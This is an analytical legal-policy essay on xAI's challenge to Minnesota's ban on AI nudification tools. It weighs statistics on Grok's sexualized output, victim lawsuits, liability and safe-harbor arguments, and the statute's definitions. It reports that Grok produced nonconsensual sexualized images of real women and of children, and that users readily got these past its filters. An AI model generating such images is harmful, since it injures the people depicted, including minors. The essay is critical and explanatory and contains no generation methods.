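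On January 8 or 9 (accounts differ), X limited Grok's image feature to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On January 14 it said that nobody could use Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither change applied to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. According to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

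Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January. By July, regulators on three continents were investigating, according to *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban* (Stan, 2026).

Later reports suggest that xAI had not fully solved the problem by the time it sued. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit fakes on Grok's platform, though some could have been old pictures that the company had failed to delete. A September report by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection is more serious for xAI because it found that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, 2026, *X continues to host CSAM content*). Bell (2026) reported in June, in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, that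 adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That figure gives a court little evidence about nudification, since most of the adult material might involve invented characters.

### Counting three million images

Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). RAINN and Ellison's office have both cited these figures more than any others from the episode. The Center is a British nonprofit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

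Researchers at the Center took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted to X from December 29 to January 8. An AI model, which Red Hot Cyber identified as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized, and the Center applied that share to all 4.6 million. For images of children, the researchers also checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18. They found 101 such images, about 0.5% of the sample.

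Sampling error adds little uncertainty to the larger estimate. With 20,000 images, the 95% margin of error is less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images on a total of 3 million. The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures, so its 95% range is proportionately much wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Sorting errors affect the 3 million estimate more than sampling does. The Center reported an F1 score of 95% for its model, a measure that combines wrongly flagged images with missed ones. If that score held for the whole sample, the true total could be between about 2.7 million and 3.3 million, depending on which kind of mistake was more common. Other researchers who studied the same surge of images also found that a large share was sexual. Conger and colleagues used two AI models on 525,000 images, checked some by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's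 posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in 53% of its sample.

The definition is a much bigger problem for using the number in this case. The Center counted a photorealistic image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. It did not look at users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether the person was real, had agreed, or was already wearing a bikini. Minnesota's law uses different criteria, which often classify the same image differently.

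| Example of an image | In the study's count? | Covered by the Minnesota law? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented woman in underwear, posted by Grok on X | Yes | No, because no real person is identifiable |
| A real woman in a bikini, edited from a photograph of her in the same bikini | Yes | No, because the edit reveals nothing new |
| A real woman in a small bikini, edited from a photograph of her in a coat | Yes | Probably, because it shows her inner thighs |
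| A realistic fake nude of a real woman, made privately in the Grok app | No, because it never appeared on X | Yes |

The number of images in the study that would violate the Minnesota law is therefore unknown. It could be well over a million, given how many users were altering other people's photographs, or far lower if most of those photographs already showed a lot of skin. The figure of 23,000 is not a count of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the legal sense, because it includes children in swimwear and the researchers took steps to avoid viewing illegal material.

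Other counts from the same weeks vary widely with the definition used. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, saw about one non-consensual sexualized image a minute, or 60 an hour, in the stream it watched on December 31, according to Indicator. Copyleaks called this estimate conservative. Common Sense Media put requests for sexually suggestive or nudifying images at nearly 6,700 an hour in early January, and the Center's estimate works out to more than 11,000 an hour.

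In March 2026, RAINN described the images to the House judiciary committee as "photorealistic sexualized images". Judge Frank used the same phrase in his September ruling when he described the "undisputed harm" of nudification technology, a passage the Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes. A court can reasonably rely on the study to conclude that Grok made sexual images on an enormous scale, but it would be a mistake to treat the 3 million images as violations that the law would have prevented.

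### The figures legislators saw

RAINN's figures on the wider market also need careful reading. Its 24 million monthly "users" of nudify apps appear to come from Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, which reported in 2023 that 34 providers' websites had drawn that many unique visitors in one month. Many of those visitors may never have made an image. RAINN's figure of 200 million visits to sixteen websites matches one in the San Francisco City Attorney's 2024 lawsuit against nudify sites. It counts visits rather than people, so one person could account for many of them.

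RAINN also told legislators that 96% of manipulated images in 2023 were sexually explicit and non-consensual and featured women. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office uses this kind of evidence to argue that nearly all nudified images are made without consent, so the injury happens at creation. The percentage closely resembles a well-known 2019 finding by the company Deeptrace that 96% of the deepfake videos it had located online were non-consensual pornography. A search of public websites is more likely to find images made to humiliate a woman than pictures that a couple made for fun and kept private. The office's claim is probably still right, since nudify services sell nude images of people who did not undress for the customer. RAINN reported that fewer than half of the apps in one study even asked about consent.

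A survey gives a better idea of how many victims there are than web traffic does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The figure leaves out victims who never found out, and some respondents may have misunderstood the question or guessed. Still, the survey suggests that the problem extends far beyond Grok.

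The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 440,000 reports "flagging child pornography created with generative AI" through June 2025. Of the numbers in the legislative record, this one is the most likely to mislead. The center runs the US clearinghouse for such reports, and technology companies file most of them because federal law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material they find on their services. Each report is a tip that can cover one file or many.

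Most of these tips probably did not involve newly made fakes. Amazon filed the vast majority of the AI-related reports the National Center received in 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation in January 2026. Amazon said it found the material while checking data it had collected from outside sources to train its models. Finding an old photograph of real abuse in training data is serious, but a ban on software that undresses children would not fix that problem. The 440,000 reports therefore show that companies found a great deal of illegal material in connection with AI, not that AI created 440,000 abuse images.

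The 70,000 reports that xAI says it has made to the National Center in 2026 are also hard to interpret. Minnesota treats them as an admission that Grok produces illegal images in large numbers. They may equally be the result of xAI searching hard for such material and reporting what it finds. A competitor that never looked would file fewer reports and appear to have a better record. A breakdown of the reports into images Grok made, images users uploaded and requests Grok refused would make the total much more informative.

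The Internet Watch Foundation's findings are more reliable on the narrower question of illegal images. Its analysts assess each image and video individually against the threshold for criminal material, according to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. Material before the House committee included the foundation's warning that offenders were using AI to make child abuse images and its discovery of a guide that recommended nudifying tools for blackmailing children. This is good evidence that the abuse exists and that some offenders use these tools for extortion. It cannot show how common the abuse is, because the analysts see only what they find or receive.

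Representative Hanson went well beyond this evidence the day after xAI sued, when she said that child sexual abuse material had "surged by 26,000% due to this tool", according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The percentage almost certainly comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, which found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. That is a rise of about 26,000%, but it covers only AI videos that one charity found, and it starts from close to zero. The foundation did not attribute the rise to nudification or to Grok. Hanson also predicted that more such material would lead to more physical violence against children, but she gave no evidence. Her simpler points, that most victims are women and children and that bullies and stalkers use these tools, have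 much better support.

### Lawsuits by people in the pictures

Some victims have already sued xAI under existing law. The Minnesota Attorney General's first brief in the case, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), cited several of these suits as evidence of what Grok can do.

The largest lawsuit is a proposed class action in federal court in northern California. Five children allege that someone used Grok Imagine to turn their photographs into child pornography, and they filed an amended complaint on July 7. Two Arkansas families sued in federal court in their state on July 23 and July 29, alleging that Grok users had done the same with photographs of their daughters, who were under 15. In Britain, a Labour member of Parliament who had criticised Musk sued in June over fake images that showed her in the lead-up to a sexual assault.

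All of these cases were still new in mid-August. Minnesota cited them as allegations, and no court had found xAI liable. They help the state mainly as examples of the harm. The California and Arkansas cases concern children, and xAI would find the ban hardest to attack where it covers sexual fakes of real children. The British case is closer to the contested part of the ban because it involves an adult and a politician. But nudity is only part of what makes the images in that case wrong. A picture of a fully clothed woman about to be assaulted could cause much the same distress, and the Minnesota law would not cover it.

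The suits also slightly weaken Minnesota's claim that it needs a new law to reach the toolmaker. If the children in California win, victims elsewhere will have a way to seek damages without relying on section 325E.91. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies that a lawsuit comes after the injury and that people who never learn of the picture cannot sue. That is true, but the new law's own right to sue has the same weakness. Only the attorney general's power to seek penalties avoids it, and he still has to learn of the image before he can act.

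YAC News, a small outlet, reported in August on another class action, which concerns Grok's training data as well as its users. A woman whose abuser filmed her as a small child alleges that xAI trained Grok on the recordings and that Grok has since generated new images of her. If she proves this, the case would support the argument that the injury begins inside the company's software, before any user asks for a picture.

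xAI has meanwhile tried to place the responsibility on users. In July it sued one of them over abuse images made with Grok, days before it sued Minnesota. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) mocked the company for this, but the suit is consistent with its position that the person who asks for an illegal image should answer for it.

Other states are now pursuing the company without a law like Minnesota's. Virginia and Oregon each sued SpaceX on November 23, according to a machine-written summary, AiSeek's *Virginia suit cites more than 20,000 images of children* (2026). They allege that SpaceX misled consumers about Grok's safety and promoted its "spicy mode" without adequate protections. SpaceX says it had appropriate safeguards. Minnesota's law, by contrast, does not require proof that a company misled its customers. Virginia's complaint cites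 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, so a court there may have to examine the number more closely than anyone has in the Minnesota case.

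## xAI's case: liability for users' images and no safe harbor

xAI does not claim a right to make or share fake nudes of unwilling people. The memorandum it filed on July 29, asking Judge Frank to block the law, accepts that Minnesota wanted to "guard its citizens against real harm" and that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from sharing such images without consent. The company objects to how the legislature went about it. In a passage that MLex's *xAI seeks preliminary injunction against enforcement of Minnesota ban on 'nudification'* (2026) quotes, xAI wrote that the law "punishes a large amount of innocuous and protected speech".

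Ellison's first response, made before his office had seen the complaint, did not address that objection. He said that using AI to make nude images of people against their will was appalling and was not one of the "worthy debates" in AI policy, according to Fortune (2026). xAI agrees that people should not make such images, but it disputes who should be liable when they do and whether the state may also ban images nobody objects to.

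The concession is a fair outline of the law xAI says it could accept. It refers to consent and sharing, neither of which the Minnesota law depends on. At the hearing on August 19, xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told Frank that the state could fix the statute by focusing on consent and sharing and by adding a safe harbor for platforms that act in good faith, as The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026) reported. A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it takes stated precautions.

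xAI gave up little by conceding this, because no judge was likely to doubt that the images do harm. But the concession helped Minnesota argue that many applications of the law are plainly valid, which makes the law harder to strike down as a whole.

### Liability without knowledge or intent

xAI reads the statute as making an image generator's operator liable if a Minnesotan gets past its filters and obtains a realistic nude picture of a colleague. On this reading, the company is just as liable as a website that sells fake nudes, even if its terms forbid such pictures, its software usually refuses to make them, and nobody at the company knows about this one.

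Courts dislike this kind of liability when it affects speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction under an ordinance that punished shops for stocking obscene books, even if the owner didn't know what was in them. The Court reasoned that a careful owner would then sell only the books he had inspected, so customers would lose access to lawful books too. In *Video Software Dealers v. Webster* (1992), the Eighth Circuit also struck down a Missouri law that barred video shops from renting violent films to minors, partly because a shop could break it without knowing what was on the tape.

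The objection could still apply even though Minnesota's law is civil. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let private citizens win defamation damages more easily than public officials could, but still barred states from holding a publisher liable without fault.

These decisions give xAI its best argument, provided a court agrees that the Minnesota law regulates speech. Even then, xAI differs from a bookseller, who cannot read every book on the shelves. Its software produces each picture and can check it before the user sees it. But automatic checks make mistakes, and the law holds the company liable for those mistakes no matter how good the checks are.

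The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answers this objection by arguing that xAI clearly knows how to find and count illegal uses of Grok Imagine, has failed to stop them, and cannot disown the "natural and probable consequences" of its technology. That may be a good reason to hold xAI responsible, but it does not explain why the law should also apply to a company that took every reasonable precaution.

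The office could also have answered that a company "allows" nudification only if it knowingly or carelessly permits it. The office notes in its brief that federal judges must consider a narrowing interpretation from the agency that enforces a law, and it offers one to protect parody but none for "allow". A narrower meaning would have weakened xAI's objection, but it would also have required the state to prove fault in every case.

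Minnesota could make a stronger argument from product liability. Manufacturers often have to pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if they were careful, because they are best placed to prevent the defect and can spread its cost across all their customers. The office cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product under product liability law. An image generator that undresses people despite its maker's own rules looks similarly defective. But product liability compensates people for their losses, while the Minnesota law adds a state penalty that need not match anyone's loss.

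### What a safe harbor would have to require

Congress wrote a safe harbor into copyright law in 1998. When a user uploads a pirated film to a video site, the site can avoid damages if it did not know about the film, removes it promptly after the owner complains, and cuts off repeat offenders. The site does not have to catch every pirated film in advance.

Assistant Attorney General Janine Kimble told Frank that terms of service are not enough, and noted that xAI was still reporting tens of thousands of users who made such images, according to The Next Web. She is right about terms of service, because the owner of a nudify site could post a rule against undressing people and carry on as before. But the copyright rule requires a company to act as well as publish a policy, and a rule for image generators could do the same by requiring a company to test its filters before releasing a feature,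 repair known failures within a fixed time and give the state its test results.

The comparison with copyright is imperfect because the 1998 rule protects services that store other people's material, while Grok Imagine makes the picture itself. That difference is a reason to demand more of a company that runs an image generator, but it hardly justifies giving the company no way to comply.

Dunn also told the court that legislators had not weighed the free-speech problems before they passed the law. That goes too far, since Representative Hanson said the exemption for tools that need technical skill was meant to respect the First Amendment. But the exemption doesn't help a company whose tool is easy to use and whose filters usually work, so Dunn's complaint is fairer about companies like that than about the whole bill.

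xAI is an awkward company to make the case for a safe harbor. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough to get sexualized images from Grok in late December, so many users had no controls to evade. A safe harbor that required reasonable precautions might not have covered xAI then. A competitor with stronger filters and no "Spicy" mode would have a more sympathetic case against the same statute.

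### What the penalties could add up to

If users obtained 100,000 covered images, and a court counted each as one use and imposed the $500,000 maximum every time, the total would be $50 billion.

A company's filter mainly determines how close it comes to that figure. Suppose users try a million times to nudify a real person, and the court again counts each success as one use.

| Attempts the filter stops | Images that get through | Maximum state penalty |
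|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | $5 billion |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $500 million |
| 99.99% | 100 | $50 million |
| 99.999% | 10 | $5 million |

Even a very good filter, one that stops 99.99% of attempts, would leave the company facing a possible $50 million, which is xAI's point. But the same numbers weaken its complaint that the law treats careful and careless companies alike. Although strict liability excuses none of the remaining failures, each improvement in the filter reduces what the company could owe, and a company that stops 99.99% of attempts risks one-hundredth as much as one that stops 99%.

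A million attempts is also probably more than one service would see from Minnesota in a year. Common Sense Media estimated nearly 6,700 requests an hour for sexually suggestive or nudifying images at the height of the Grok episode. If that pace lasted a year and half a percent of the requests came from Minnesota, the state's total would be about 290,000. The half a percent is a guess, and the pace was exceptional, though the estimate leaves out requests in Grok's private app. A filter that blocked 99.99% of these requests would let through about 29 images, for a maximum penalty of about $15 million. To reach $50 billion, or 100,000 images, the filter would have to fail about one time in three, or a court would have to count images made far outside Minnesota.

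All of these totals are maximums. A judge could set the penalty at $500 an image, which would reduce $50 billion to $50 million. Minnesota courts have considered a defendant's good or bad faith when setting civil penalties, as in *State v. Alpine Air Products* (1992), and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. A company that had tried hard to prevent nudification would have a good chance of paying far less than the maximum, but it could not know how much less until a judge ruled. Any damages from victims' own lawsuits would be extra.

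### Why a company might withdraw lawful features

A company can reduce this risk by making its filter stricter, but a stricter filter also refuses more harmless requests. Suppose a service handles 10 million photo edits, and 100,000 of them are attempts to nudify someone. At one setting, the filter stops 99.99% of those attempts, letting ten through, but wrongly refuses 2% of the other requests. That would block 198,000 lawful edits, some perhaps because a holiday photo shows a lot of skin. The company has a strong reason to accept those refusals, because each nude image that gets through could cost it $500,000, while a mistaken refusal only annoys a customer.

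If the company considers even ten images too many, it can stop editing photographs of people. Users could then no longer use the service to restore a grandparent's wedding picture or remove a stranger from a family snapshot, although the Minnesota law permits both. A penalty for unlawful images can therefore restrict lawful ones, which First Amendment lawyers call a chilling effect.

xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota. Its supporting declaration describes an "image-editing feature" that the company can deactivate selectively. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office treats this as an admission that xAI can obey the law cheaply, by turning off nudification and leaving the rest of Grok Imagine alone. That is a generous reading of the phrase. The feature that undresses people is also the one that restores old photographs, so turning it off would remove both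 uses. If xAI can separate them reliably, however, it has much less to complain about.

xAI's evidence on this point was thin when the state filed its brief on August 14, consisting of one declaration and one exhibit, a copy of a policy. The state says that the declaration lacks specific details about any harm and that xAI gave no figure for its losses. Lost revenue is a weak basis for an injunction in any case. Users' loss of the ability to edit their own photographs is a stronger basis, but Minnesota disputes xAI's right to speak for them.

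xAI did change Grok in Minnesota after the law took effect, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. The behaviour of other image generators in August and September would be better evidence of a chilling effect, since their makers faced the same penalties and had no lawsuit to win.

### What xAI's enforcement figures can show

xAI uses its enforcement record to show that it is trying. Its policy forbids "nudifying real persons", and it has sued a user over abuse images made with Grok. By its own count for 2026, it had suspended more than 50,000 accounts and sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children more than 70,000 reports, which led to 244 arrests, as News From The States reported. By the day xAI sued, that came to roughly 340 reports a day.

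Minnesota cites the same numbers as proof of the problem's scale. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office adds that this happened while the federal and state laws xAI calls sufficient were already in force. It also objects that xAI gave no comparable figures for the lawful images xAI says the ban would suppress.

These figures don't support as much as either side claims. They count what xAI caught, whether or not its filters had worked, but the dispute over a safe harbor depends on how often the filters fail. The total number of images also matters. If Grok Imagine made 100 million images in the period and each report concerned one of them, 70,000 reports would amount to seven for every 10,000 images. If it made 10 million, the rate would be 70 for every 10,000. Even the lower rate would mean an appalling number of abuse images, but it would support xAI's claim that most of what the product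 makes is harmless.

The reports to the National Center concern children, so they are limited evidence about the disputed part of the law. xAI does not claim that anyone has a right to make sexual images of real children, and the hard constitutional questions are about images of adults. Companies have no similar duty to report fake nudes of adults to the center, so the number of reports could be much the same whether Grok produced very few such images or a great many.

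The office is right that xAI should have supplied numbers about lawful images, but the total output of colouring pages would not have helped, because the Minnesota law does not cover them. To show that the law is overbroad, xAI needs to show how many of the images the law covers are lawful, such as pictures that the subject requested. Neither side has offered an estimate.

The risk warning in SpaceX's share offering helps xAI more than Minnesota suggests. SpaceX wrote that it "may not have insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI, which is consistent with xAI's claim that no company can guarantee users will never misuse an image generator. But lawyers write such warnings to protect a company from its shareholders, so the passage is weak evidence for either side.

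### What outside commentators think

Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar who was about to join the University of Minnesota's law faculty, thinks xAI has strong arguments, according to MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He said a company could be liable even if it tried to stop users from nudifying images, and that the threat of half a million dollars in fines might discourage companies from offering the technology at all. He thought the most important problem was probably that the law applies even if the person pictured consents, unlike many other laws on intimate images.

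Kosseff did not predict that xAI would win. He called the law's goal noble, said that much of the law on AI and speech was unsettled, and expected the courts to take years to give clear guidance. He also saw no debate about whether states may regulate intimate images of children.

Elizabeth Nolan Brown, who writes about sex and technology for the libertarian magazine Reason, is more certain. In *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026), she argues that xAI "should win". She thinks the conduct worth stopping is digitally undressing people without consent and then sharing the pictures to harass or embarrass them. That assumes that making the picture is not itself an injury, but Minnesota's main argument is that it is. Her objection to banning tools that people use on photographs of themselves does not depend on this assumption and is harder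 for the state to answer.

Brown also cites Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt, who is himself critical of Musk's company. Masnick points out that sexual images of minors are already illegal under state and federal law, and that the Minnesota law isn't limited to minors. This is a useful correction to the state's rhetoric, since the first sentence of its main brief emphasizes child sexual abuse material. The law would still add something for children, because existing criminal laws generally require proof that the offender acted knowingly, while the Minnesota law would let a child's family sue the toolmaker without that proof.

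The US Justice Department made a similar comparison in its filing of August 18. The Next Web reported that the department took no position on whether Frank should block the law, although headlines described it as backing xAI. The department argued that federal law is narrower because it requires a person to act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and applies to adults only if they do not consent. These differences closely match xAI's objections, but they do not make the Minnesota law unconstitutional, because a state may go further than Congress unless federal law or the Constitution prevents it.

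The department is also less neutral than Kosseff. Its filing cited executive orders that call for a single national AI standard in place of "50 discordant state ones", and the Trump administration has pushed to override state AI laws. The department's view that federal law already covers the problem is part of that campaign and carries less weight than the specific gaps it identified in the statute.

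### The companies' other lawsuits over state AI laws

Musk's companies have challenged several state laws on AI, with mixed results. X sued Minnesota in April 2025 over its ban on using deepfakes to influence elections. The company objected that the state was replacing platforms' judgment with its own and threatening them with criminal liability if they got it wrong, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). xAI makes a similar argument about nudification. In both cases, the company says that fear of a penalty will lead it to block lawful material. A court denied other challengers of the election law a preliminary injunction, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the denial in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026).

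X has a stronger Section 230 argument against Minnesota's election deepfake law than xAI has against the nudify ban. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told MPR News in *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) that the election law would be illegal to the extent that it made a platform liable for content its users created. He was referring to Section 230, which is less likely to protect a company whose own software made the picture.

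In Colorado, xAI challenged a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that in late April 2026 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on a planned motion from xAI. The order helped xAI but did not decide whether its arguments were right. Colorado's attorney general had joined the request to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace or amend the law before it took effect.

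xAI fared worse in California, where it sued on December 29, 2025, over a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The law took effect three days later and covers models released since 2022, according to PPC Land. xAI argued that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets without compensation and also violated the First Amendment, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported.

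A federal judge refused to block the California law in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The ruling does not bind any court in Minnesota, and the two laws have little in common. But xAI had almost five months after that ruling to prepare its Minnesota case, and it still submitted only one declaration and no estimate of how many lawful images the ban would prevent its users from making.

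## Which images the law covers

xAI says that Minnesota has banned harmless pictures of people in swimwear along with fake nudes. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office partly agrees. In its main brief it accepts that the law applies when software takes a fully clothed person and shows that person in a speedo, and it defends that result. The sharper disagreements are over satire, over whether the subject's consent should matter, and over how far a court could narrow the wording. No court has interpreted it yet. Judge Frank wrote in September that the constitutional issues "are complex" and left them for later in the case, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

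### A definition written for unwanted touching

The law's list of intimate parts comes from Minnesota's definitions for sexual assault. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) lists the "primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast of a human being". Legislators wrote this list to define unlawful touching, and it suits that purpose because putting a hand on a stranger's inner thigh wrongs them, even though shorts would leave the same skin bare.

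The criminal law also has limits that exclude innocent conduct. Prosecutors must show that the touching had "sexual or aggressive intent" and, usually, that the other person did not consent, so a physiotherapist who treats a runner's groin commits no crime. The nudification law adopts the list without either limit. It therefore applies when an easy-to-use tool adds a realistic inner thigh to someone's picture, whatever the picture is for.

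The bill as introduced relied instead on the state's deepfake law, which lists the genitals, pubic area, anus and, for a woman, the nipple. Ordinary swimwear hides all of these, so the original bill's definition was close to what people usually mean by a fake nude. xAI's lawyers say the state should have used that definition, according to FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*.

The longer list protects victims much better. Many of the women whom Grok's users targeted last winter were shown in bikinis, and the deepfake law's list would have missed most of those pictures. Legislators changed the definition ten months before the surge, so they can't have been responding to it, but the added protection is a good reason to keep the new definition.

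The longer list also creates a gap that the shorter one did not have. The law covers only an intimate part that the original picture did not show, and a photograph of a woman in a bikini already shows part of her breasts. If software removes the bikini top, a defence lawyer could argue that the original already showed the breast. That argument would fail under the deepfake law's list, because the original showed no nipple. A judge would probably reject it under the enacted law too, because the newly bare part of the breast was not visible in the original.

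The law should not cover edits that leave people fully clothed. The criminal statute lists touching "the clothing covering the immediate area of the intimate parts" separately from touching the parts themselves, which implies that "intimate parts" means the body, not the clothing over it. On this reading, an edit that swaps a woman's coat for a sweater does not depict her breasts, even if it shows their shape.

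### Eight images under the statute

The table applies the definition in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* to eight images from a general image generator such as Grok Imagine. The definition requires an identifiable person, a newly shown intimate part and a realistic result. The parties have argued directly about most of the images, but the entries for the clothing try-on, the picture made from a name and the cartoon follow from each side's general argument.

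| Image | Does the law apply? xAI | Does the law apply? Minnesota | Best reading of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A realistic fake nude made from a classmate's photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fully clothed person shown in a speedo | Yes | Yes | Yes, because it shows the inner thighs |
| The president and cabinet members shirtless in the Reflecting Pool | Yes | No | Unclear |
| A male politician as a shirtless strongman | Yes | No if it is parody, though the brief also tells satirists to avoid automatic tools | Yes, if it looks real, comes from a clothed photograph, and a man's chest is a "breast" |
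| A shopper's photograph edited to show her in shorts | Yes | Yes, if the shorts reveal an intimate part | Yes, if the shorts are short enough |
| An adult's nude edit of her own photograph | Yes | Yes, but she can pose for a real one | Yes |
| A realistic nude of a real person, made from a name alone | Yes | No, if the law requires a photograph | Probably not |
| An obvious cartoon of a naked politician | No | No | No |

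The legislature had fake nudes of classmates in mind, and xAI's argument about the definition would not exclude them from the law. A cartoon falls outside the law almost as clearly, because nobody would mistake a drawn body for a real one. Most of the dispute is about images that fall between these two.

### Swimsuits and clothing try-ons

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says xAI has misunderstood the law's purpose. According to the office, the law aims to stop software from showing an intimate part that people "did not themselves choose to present to the world in a particular image". A competitive swimmer who races in a speedo has made that choice, but editing a photograph of a man in a suit and tie to put him in a speedo overrides his decision, even if he swims every morning. The office adds that a person who goes topless in public may appear that way in a photograph without triggering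 the law.

This principle is coherent, and it explains why a woman might reasonably object to a fake bikini picture. But it also commits Minnesota to saying that the law covers more than nudity. A Speedo hides the genitals and most of the buttocks but leaves bare the inner thigh and the chest, which xAI says should not be on the list.

The principle also doesn't match the statute when the person pictured requests the edit. Suppose a shopper uploads a photograph of herself in jeans to a clothing retailer's website, and the site shows her in running shorts. If the shorts are short enough to show her inner thighs, the picture reveals an intimate part, which knee-length shorts would not. The picture also meets the rest of the definition, since a try-on tool is useful only if the result looks like the customer. The retailer could owe up to $500,000 for an edit that she asked for and that few people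 would call indecent.

An attorney general probably would not sue over running shorts, but that gives the retailer limited protection. In *United States v. Stevens*, the Supreme Court refused to uphold a speech law merely because the government promised to enforce it sensibly. A victim can also sue without the attorney general's agreement. Still, the example is better evidence of how the law is drafted than of how often such cases would arise, and nobody has shown that any retailer has withdrawn a try-on tool because of the law.

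### Whether satire is exempt

xAI's best-known example is an AI-generated picture that President Trump posted himself. It shows the president, the vice president, several cabinet members and an unknown woman in bathing suits in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool, as Griffith reported in *Elon Musk's AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban* (2026). According to the complaint, the picture depicts the breast of at least the president, the vice president, the secretary of the interior and the woman. The Justice Department made the same point with a shirtless man in a swimming pool, an image that it said federal law would not cover, The Next Web reported.

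xAI probably counts one person too many. If the software invented the woman, she is not an identifiable individual and the law does not protect her.

Whether the definition covers men's bare chests is a harder question. People rarely call a man's chest a breast, and a judge could rely on ordinary usage to leave it out. But Minnesota's list ends with the words "of a human being", and other states have used narrower wording when they wanted a narrower rule. Rhode Island's sexual assault law, which USLegal's *Intimate Parts Law and Legal Definition* quotes, covers the inner thigh "of any person" but only "the breast of a female". This comparison favours xAI, as does the fact that the Minnesota Attorney General's Office never argues in its main brief that a man's bare chest falls outside the definition.

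The office says xAI is wrong about the Reflecting Pool image and another of politicians in a boxing ring. It says the law "fully exempts parody and satire" because an image must be realistic enough to make a reasonable person believe the body part is real. It argues that parody is by definition something nobody could take as fact.

That definition comes from cases about false statements. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), Hustler had printed a fake advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken encounter with his mother. Falwell could not recover damages for emotional distress, in part because no reasonable reader would have thought the story was true. The office also cites the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* in *Kohls v. Ellison*, the challenge to the state's election deepfake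 law. That law also has a realism test, but it concerns whether viewers would believe a person really said or did what the video shows.

Minnesota's nudification test concerns a body part, so an image can meet it even if the event shown is absurd. For example, nobody would believe that a photorealistic image of a shirtless governor riding a bear showed a real event, but a viewer might assume that the chest was the governor's or be unable to tell that it wasn't. The image would then be both parody under *Hustler* and nudification under the statute.

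The office's advice on the strongman example shows that it sees the difficulty. It says a picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman is "perfectly acceptable" if the satirist makes it without automatic tools, and it suggests Photoshop because viewers "could more easily" identify the result as fake. If the law exempted all parody, the choice of tool would not matter. The advice makes sense only if realistic satire made with an automatic tool such as Grok might break the law, as xAI says. The reason for preferring Photoshop is also weak, because the technical-skill exemption protects a retoucher's work even if viewers can't tell it is fake.

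A court could still accept the office's broader claim if it judged realism by everything a viewer knows. Someone who knows that the Reflecting Pool picture is a joke made with AI does not believe it shows the president's real chest. But this approach could also exclude the law's central cases. When boys at a school pass around a fake nude, their classmates often know that an app made it, and that knowledge could free the app's owner from liability. A nudify website could also escape liability by stamping "AI-generated" across every picture. A judge could try to consider clues in the scene, such as a bear, and disregard labels and rumours. The phrase "so realistic" gives some support for looking mainly at the picture itself, but the statute does not distinguish clues in the scene from labels and rumours.

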